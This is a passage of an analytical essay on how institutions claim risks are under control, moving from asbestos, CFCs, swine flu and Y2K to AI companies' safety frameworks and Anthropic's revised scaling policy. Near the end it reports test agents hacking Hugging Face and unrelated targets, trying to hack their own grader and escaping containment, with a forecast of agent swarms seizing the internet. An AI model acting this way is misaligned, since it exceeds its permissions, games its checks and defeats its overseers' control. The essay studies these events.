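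The standard of proof was also lower. Under a 1977 American law, EPA could regulate a substance if it could reasonably expect the substance to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. DuPont, the largest producer, had publicly promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. In early 1988 three senators reminded the company of this promise. It refused at first to stop production, but agreed later the same month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well. Unlike Murray's assurance about asbestos dust, DuPont's included a condition under which the company would change course, so outsiders could hold it to its promise.

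Officials also had no earlier assurances to defend, because before 1974 hardly anyone had considered whether CFCs could harm the ozone layer. This fits the idea that early claims of control cause delay, but it is weak evidence because the ozone case differed from asbestos in so many other ways.

### Did the claims cause the delays?

Asbestos would probably have stayed in use for a long time even if Murray had said nothing in 1906. It was cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused, and manufacturers' cartels worked to keep substitutes off the market. Some American oil refineries were using one substitute, mineral wool, as early as the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg say only that Murray's remark "may have influenced" the inquiry. Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005) describes a leaded petrol industry that ignored early warnings and, as profits grew, paid scientists who were willing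 to support it.

There was also real scientific doubt. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by about ten, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50. As smoking spread, it became much harder to tell from a death certificate what part asbestos had played in a death. The preface to the 2001 collection suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

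Claims of control may also accompany delay without causing it. A ministry under pressure from an industry is likely both to reassure the public and to put off new rules, and it might have put them off even without the reassurance. The agency's collections cannot settle this, because their editors mostly chose hazards that turned out to be real and that governments had handled late. Testing the idea would also require cases where institutions gave the same assurance and then acted quickly, and cases where they gave no assurance and still delayed.

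Estimates of what earlier action would have achieved can show how much harm a delay did, but not whether an assurance caused the delay. According to a study for Greenpeace, banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Mégie (2006) recommends a similar scenario for ozone, in which governments took precautions early.

To show that an early claim of control changes what is done later, you would need to compare two authorities that had the same evidence at the same time and faced similar costs, where only one claimed that the risk was under control. Acid rain doesn't meet these conditions. Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur from power stations was damaging its environment, and Britain did not accept the link until 1985, but much of the sulphur falling on Norway came from Britain, so the two countries faced different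 costs. Scrapie comes closer. In the mid-1970s American and British officials had the same research on a possible link to human brain disease. The US Department of Agriculture decided to keep infected sheep out of human and animal food, but Britain's farm ministry did not. But scrapie was much more common in Britain, so the same precaution would have cost British farmers more.

The closest comparison is probably between children's and adults' privacy in the United States, which involved the same industry and regulator in the same year. The White House had expressed more confidence in self-regulation to protect adults' privacy than children's, and only children got a law. But children also attracted more sympathy, and a law covering only their data cost companies less, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the claim either.

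Officials sometimes wrote down their reasons, which is more direct evidence. The FTC's staff in 1999 and Defra in 2006 both cited voluntary arrangements as a reason compulsory rules could wait, although either explanation could have been an excuse.

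## How often do such claims turn out to be right?

Asbestos, BSE and the Space Shuttle *Challenger* are famous partly because people in authority said the danger was under control and were wrong. Hardly anyone writes about a dam that engineers called safe and that is still standing. Someone who knows only the famous cases therefore cannot tell whether such claims are usually wrong or only occasionally wrong.

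The cases historians choose to write about can give a misleading failure rate, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Suppose institutions claim 1,000 times that a risk is under control, and 50 of those claims turn out to be wrong. If historians write about 40 of the wrong claims and ten of the correct ones, 80 per cent of the claims in the history books will be wrong, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

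The European Environment Agency's first collection of case histories has this bias, although its editors tried to reduce it. They asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received none they considered suitable, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second collection.

Claims of control can also seem more reliable than they are, because people count them as correct until somebody notices the harm. In 1920, Montague Murray's assurance about asbestos dust would have counted as correct. Assurances about carbon nanotubes might be in the same position now.

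### Four possible outcomes

A fair test needs cases where institutions claimed control and cases where they did not, whether or not serious harm followed.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution claimed control** | BSE: British ministers said beef was safe, and people later died of the human form of the disease. | MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine: health agencies kept recommending it after a small study in 1998 suggested a link to autism. Large studies found no link. |
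| **Institution warned of danger** | CFCs: American regulators banned these gases from most spray cans seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. | Swine flu: in 1976 the US government prepared for a deadly epidemic that never came. |

The swine flu warning began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill in January 1976, and one died. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four had symptoms, all minor.

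Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, was affecting one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Many of the scientists who advised Ford had thought the vaccine was safe and that there was little to lose, so the government was too confident in the vaccine as well as too alarmed about the flu. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, because the virus could have killed millions if it had returned.

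One case in each cell shows only that all four outcomes happen. You would have to count every case in the top row to find out how often claims of control are right. You would also need to count the bottom row to know whether such claims are informative, because an institution that reassures people about everything will often be right by luck.

Nobody seems to have counted how often claims that a risk is under control turn out to be right, but researchers have tried to count how often warnings do. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a study that Edward Lawless published in 1977. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Lawless chose the cases before the outcomes of many were known, which removes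 some of the selection bias, but he included only warnings that had become controversial.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have shown at the time which warnings were true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage did not indicate whether a warning was true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

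Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this by collecting cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them in a handful of works, including Mazur's book.

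The researchers counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had taken a compulsory measure, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then in national reviews, and then in individual studies.

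| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

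The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats does not apply to people. American regulators were slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food, although reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest again. Only saccharin and irradiation involved a technology that people feared.

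The study is good evidence that people use the phrase "false alarm" too freely, since the danger was real in nearly a third of the cases. Calling a warning false is a kind of reassurance, so the result also gives some reason to doubt claims that a risk is under control. But most of the people who called these warnings false were commentators, not the institutions responsible for the risk.

The study cannot show how often regulators raise false alarms. That would require checking a fair sample of all regulations. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, but supporting that conclusion would also require a comparable count of those dangers.

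The definition also keeps the number of false alarms down, because proving that something is harmless is very difficult. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent of the total.

The requirement for government action leaves out harm caused by fear alone. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, though the evidence did not support the claims. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until a version of Bendectin returned in 2013. Hansen and his colleagues put Bendectin among the cases where regulators never acted. They also listed the British scare over contraceptive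 pills as a real risk. That was correct, but their categories do not record that the warning probably did more harm than good.

The statistician Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. For example, the researchers had treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were justified. They had also treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Mazur and Hansen's group disagree about some cases too. In 1959 the US government warned that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Mazur calls this a false alarm, while Hansen's group calls it undecided.

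### Wildavsky's case against too much precaution

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that precaution causes deaths, even when the danger is real. In his view, societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids anything not yet proved safe prevents these mistakes and the learning that comes from them.

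One of his arguments, as summarised by Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political theorists, is that banning a chemical with a long record and very low toxicity may lead people to use a replacement that scientists know much less about. Something similar happened when American refiners replaced the lead in petrol with MTBE, which then polluted wells, although lead was a serious danger.

Another argument is that expensive safety rules may cause some deaths while preventing others, because they make people slightly poorer. Richer people tend to live longer, since they can afford better food, housing and medical care. If every $20 million of lost income led to one extra death, a rule that cost $100 million and saved three lives would cause five deaths. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, describes the test Wildavsky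 drew from this argument, that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because illness also makes people poorer and researchers disagree about how many deaths a given loss of income causes.

Nuclear power is probably the strongest example for Wildavsky's side. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed many of its reactors early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Hansen and Tickner defend the earlier American slowdown in building reactors by pointing out that accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers, and that rising costs had already led utilities to postpone many plants. But the dangers of nuclear power could be real and still be smaller than those of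 the alternative.

Trial and error works only when mistakes are small, quick to appear and possible to reverse. Farmers can abandon a bad seed after one season, but by the time doctors had counted the deaths from asbestos, many more workers had breathed the fibres. Wildavsky accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent very large harms. He therefore disagreed with supporters of precaution mostly about how many hazards are of that kind, and who has to show that a hazard is.

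The philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette treats the same choice as one between false positives and false negatives. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, she accepts that researchers in pure science should mainly avoid false positives, because nobody's welfare depends on the answer. Where people could be hurt, she thinks false negatives are usually worse. Wildavsky would reply that a needless ban can also hurt people.

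### The year 2000 problem

Many early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so their software would read the year 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the faults. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that it had been a false alarm.

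A precaution that worked looks the same afterwards as one that was unnecessary, because nothing happens in either case. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the estimated $100 billion spent on preparations in the United States had been justified. It also reported evidence that part of the threat had been much smaller than experts had thought. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 implied a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower.

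The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the Y2K threat before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He pointed out that neither Italy, which began late and concentrated on critical systems, nor eastern Europe, which did almost nothing, had serious trouble. Most small American businesses also got through, apparently by repairing whatever broke. He thought most organisations should have done the same, except with a few systems that could not be allowed to fail.

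In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's international year 2000 work, lists faults that engineers found in time, including a British anti-aircraft missile system that would not have fired and a Swedish nuclear reactor that shut down when its operators set the clock forward. Engineers did not catch every fault in time. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong test results. Some who had a high risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further tests.

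Italy is a weaker comparison than it seems, because it still spent about $97 per telephone line on the millennium bug in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, according to figures that Thomas cites. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, by the computer scientist Nir Oren in The Conversation, argues that late starters could also use tools and corrected software that others had already paid for. Quiggin replies that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too. But somebody had to go first, and Thomas's examples show that some systems needed fixing before they failed. Thomas agrees that consultants and suppliers, among others, exaggerated the threat. The hazard was real, but governments and companies probably spent far more than they needed to.

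The case also counts against the idea that institutions systematically play down new risks, as do some AI companies' public warnings about their own products. Quiggin explains the overspending by who would have been blamed. A manager who waited for things to break would have been blamed for any failure, and American juries had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk, whereas one who spent too much could say that the spending had worked. Officials had similar reasons to overreact to swine flu, which would have struck as suddenly as a terrorist attack. Institutions' statements may therefore depend less on how new a risk is than on how soon and how clearly they would be blamed.

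### How much a reassurance should change your mind

You can learn very little from an institution's claims even if most of them are right. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, explains why. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous and the other 900 are safe. A government department reassures the public about 95 per cent of the safe ones and 85 per cent of the dangerous ones. An independent reviewer reassures the public about 90 per cent of the safe ones but only 30 per cent of the dangerous ones.

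| | Dangerous technologies it calls safe | Safe technologies it calls safe | Total it calls safe | Chance that one it calls safe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 85 | 855 | 940 | 85 ÷ 940 ≈ 9.0% |
| Reviewer | 30 | 810 | 840 | 30 ÷ 840 ≈ 3.6% |

A listener who thinks a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent if the department calls it safe, or to about 3.6 per cent if the reviewer does. The department's reassurances are right 91 per cent of the time (855 ÷ 940), but they would be right 90 per cent of the time if it called every technology safe without looking. Its reassurance carries little information because it would probably have said the same thing if the technology had been dangerous.

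The reviewer is more useful than the department, but it also declines to reassure people about 90 safe technologies, twice as many as the department does, and Wildavsky would want to know what people lost through those delays. The department withholds reassurance from only 60 technologies, of which 15 are dangerous, so its refusal should also inform the listener, raising the estimated chance of danger from 10 per cent to 25.

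The result also depends on the starting figure. If we start from Mazur's finding that 18 of 31 controversial warnings were valid, a warning has a 58 per cent chance of being valid. A reassurance from the department lowers that chance only to 55 per cent, and one from the reviewer lowers it to 32 per cent. Even a fairly reliable reassurance may therefore leave considerable doubt once a warning has become a public controversy.

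In Britain, the MMR scare came two years after the government admitted that BSE had probably infected people. Health officials told parents that the vaccine was safe, and they were right. But parents had heard the same thing about beef, and the share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in 1998 to about 80 per cent in 2004. Better evidence of the vaccine's safety came from researchers in several countries who compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and could have reported a link to autism if they had found one.

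## How do AI companies describe the risks of their own models?

The public learns more from a reassurance if the speaker has said beforehand what would make them withdraw it, as DuPont did over CFCs. Several AI companies have gone further by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

In most frameworks, the company promises certain safeguards if its model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, if a company finds that its new model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, its framework might require filters that block such help and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The strictest frameworks also require the company to stop developing or releasing the model until these safeguards are ready.

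A company can promise to add safeguards if one of its models reaches a set threshold of dangerous ability. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on this promise, because a company that expects no model to reach the threshold gives up nothing by making it. The promise works only if tests can detect the ability and someone inside the company can insist on the safeguards when a release is due.

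A company can also cite its safety framework to claim that it has risks under control. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the leading companies poor marks for safety. Google replied that its framework dealt with severe risks "before they manifest", The Independent reported.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more capable models, much as the NIH in 1976 had matched laboratory precautions to guesses about the dangers of genetic experiments. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined, expecting to define them as it learned more.

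Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared to contain a pledge to pause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. But a footnote always allowed an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

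Anthropic (2026) publicly logs changes to the policy and some lapses in following it. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it applied the third-level safeguards for the first time and narrowed their security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

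Like Anthropic's standard, NASA's standard for O-rings loosened through small changes that each looked reasonable. But a late test is much less serious than a burnt seal, and Anthropic announced its changes publicly. Outsiders can trace the loosening only because the company kept a log of the changes.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected models to cross the danger thresholds at clear moments, which would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory,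 but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

An AI model that fails a biology test is unlikely to pose a serious biological risk, but one that passes may not pose one either. While models failed these tests, the results supported the claim that the risk was under control. Once they passed, the company had only weak evidence that they were dangerous. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

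Anthropic also blamed governments, which it said had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and wrote that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company acting alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Its underlying argument was that if it stopped and others carried on, less careful companies would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

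Williams and Freund report a further reason for the change in policy, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring heavy costs or even a pause. The decision also left much room for judgement. Anthropic's log records that on 10 February 2026 the company concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold.

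| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, with an exception for reckless rivals. | No pledge. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause. |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic would need stronger security at higher capability levels. | Anthropic recommends the stronger security to the whole industry. |
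| AI that does AI research | A model able to replace a junior researcher would oblige Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks. | The threshold is AI that doubles the pace of progress, and Anthropic no longer promises that explanation. |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models. | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals. |

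Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to use the new Risk Reports to describe any gap between its own precautions and those it thinks the whole industry needs. An outside expert must review a report only under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met when version 3.0 came out. In April 2026 the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

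Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped its pledge to pause, but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and keeping the pledge but using its exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much danger it was adding. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they also expect a report that admits unacceptable risk to cause far less alarm than a broken pledge would have, and they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

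They are probably right that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. But outsiders could remind Anthropic of it, as the senators reminded DuPont of its own, and outsiders now have no such pledge to cite.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and limits risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

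All 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on finding dangers that nobody had yet listed, so their frameworks hardly address unknown risks. They all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

A score of 18 per cent measures the quality of a company's documents, not how safe the company is. A careless company with a good document would therefore score higher than a careful one with a thin document. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, to write its framework. They assessed the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, not version 3.0.

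The study describes its criteria as aspirational and concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It did not score an airline or a nuclear operator for comparison, so it is unclear how a good company in an older industry would score. Its most useful figure is probably 54 per cent, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median score.

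A second study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), examined the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025. It sorted the framework's provisions by strength, according to what they allow, encourage, request or demand, and compared them with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, and the study found no demands.

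OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can make decisions without it and can reject its advice. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. If a rival releases a highly dangerous system, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that it announces the change, keeps them more protective than the rival's and judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

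Some of this study's claims go too far. The researchers describe the framework as "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary document could require anything. The description is also less accurate now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Because OpenAI had stopped using the "medium" label for dangerous abilities, the researchers concluded that it encourages the release of models at that level. Requiring no extra safeguards is closer to allowing a release than to encouraging it. They also relied on a May 2024 announcement to write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-led the board's safety committee, but he had left it that September. The finding about the chief executive's power to override advice does not depend on any of these points.

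The third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning their preparations for extreme risks from future systems. According to the institute's summary, no company scored above C− in that area, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

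| Company | Framework score, SaferAI | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | F |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. They also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their business conduct and positions on new laws justified. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents do not quite support this,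 at least for Anthropic, which still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do. But it no longer promises to hold back a model whose risk it cannot make acceptable.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI and that several of the experts share its fears. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are true.

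SaferAI and the institute rank some companies differently, partly because SaferAI counted only written commitments. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but well below it in the index. Both studies found low standards everywhere, but their findings are not fully independent, because the institute took its indicators for judging frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence.

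The companies have a reasonable defence. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their methods over decades, often after accidents, while the oldest AI framework dates from 2023. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them. Anthropic has also promised to publish the gaps in its protection, which Alyeska never did with its oil-spill plan. Admitting gaps makes a framework less of a fantasy document, but readers of a Risk Report can't make the company close them.

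### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry, including his own company, was moving too fast (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that if nobody checked this process, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

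Amodei's other reason was an incident at OpenAI. The company had disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as running programs and visiting websites. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the system grading them.

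*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how agents from leading companies escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked outside websites. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to seize control of the entire internet. This forecast is his own judgement, and he did not give a probability.

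Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that he was not proposing to halt training.

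Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both supported the Anthropic chief executive's call for an AI slowdown, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

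The people with the most money at stake were now telling the public that control was not assured.

### Candour, self-interest or "ours to handle"

There is good evidence that the warnings were sincere. They followed a real failure, and many employees had given similar warnings before their bosses did. It would also be odd for a company that only wanted publicity to let outside evaluators watch its training, since they might find something embarrassing.

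Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies also had something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and midterm elections were approaching. A company that looks cautious may win public favour and help write the rules it will have to follow. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

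Profit is a plausible but incomplete explanation for these warnings. Telling investors that products like yours might soon take over the internet could discourage them from buying shares. President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, so the companies were also contradicting the government that regulates them. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so a profit motive does not show that the warning is false.

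Judging by their own words, AI companies seem to think that AI is dangerous but that they are the ones to handle it. Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A coordinated slowdown, he wrote, would give companies time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Anthropic had used a similar argument in February to explain why it would not promise to pause alone. Altman had also expressed confidence that month that the industry could develop AI safely. So these leaders still thought their own companies should keep building AI, even though they doubted that anyone could control it at its current pace.

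Anthropic and OpenAI may be right that the public is safer with them in the lead, since their likely replacements could be less careful. But every company can think this about itself, and a company's sincere belief that it is careful is weak evidence that it is.

A better test is whether a company would accept a limit that let a rival catch up. In July, the Future of Life Institute complained that the pause companies had earlier called for would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped together, on identical and verifiable terms. None had offered to stop first. Anthropic partly answered this complaint by admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The slowdown still depended mostly on agreement, and Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were pushing the industry to accelerate.

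Fear of blame may also explain why AI companies warn about the risks of their products when asbestos makers did not. If a company's AI agents hijacked a large part of the internet, the damage would be immediate, unlike asbestos disease, and investigators might trace it to the company within days.

### Low risk now, high risk later

Some people at AI companies combine reassurance about current models with alarming forecasts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), judged that current models posed low risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety reported both judgements in its newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026).

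The two do not contradict each other. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). If today's models are much safer than that, most of the danger must come from future models. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not based on past cases, so the arithmetic shows only what his view implies.

A company that says "our models are low-risk" is claiming control only over its present models, and it has to make that claim again for each new one. The tests behind the claim are also becoming less decisive, as Anthropic found with biology and with automated research. Anyone who takes the statement as a general verdict on the company's work will be more reassured than Hubinger himself is.

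Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and told the US government. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

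The statement names the hazard only in general terms, and outsiders cannot check the evidence. The companies have good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could help attackers before the systems are repaired. The government knows more than the public and may have checked the findings, but it reportedly wanted more than safeguards. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team co-ordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement announced no pause. Outsiders can judge the assurance only when the companies publish the weaknesses or somebody else finds them.

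## What have governments said about frontier AI, and what have they left to companies?

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government published its plan for regulating AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields, but would have no legal duty to do so.

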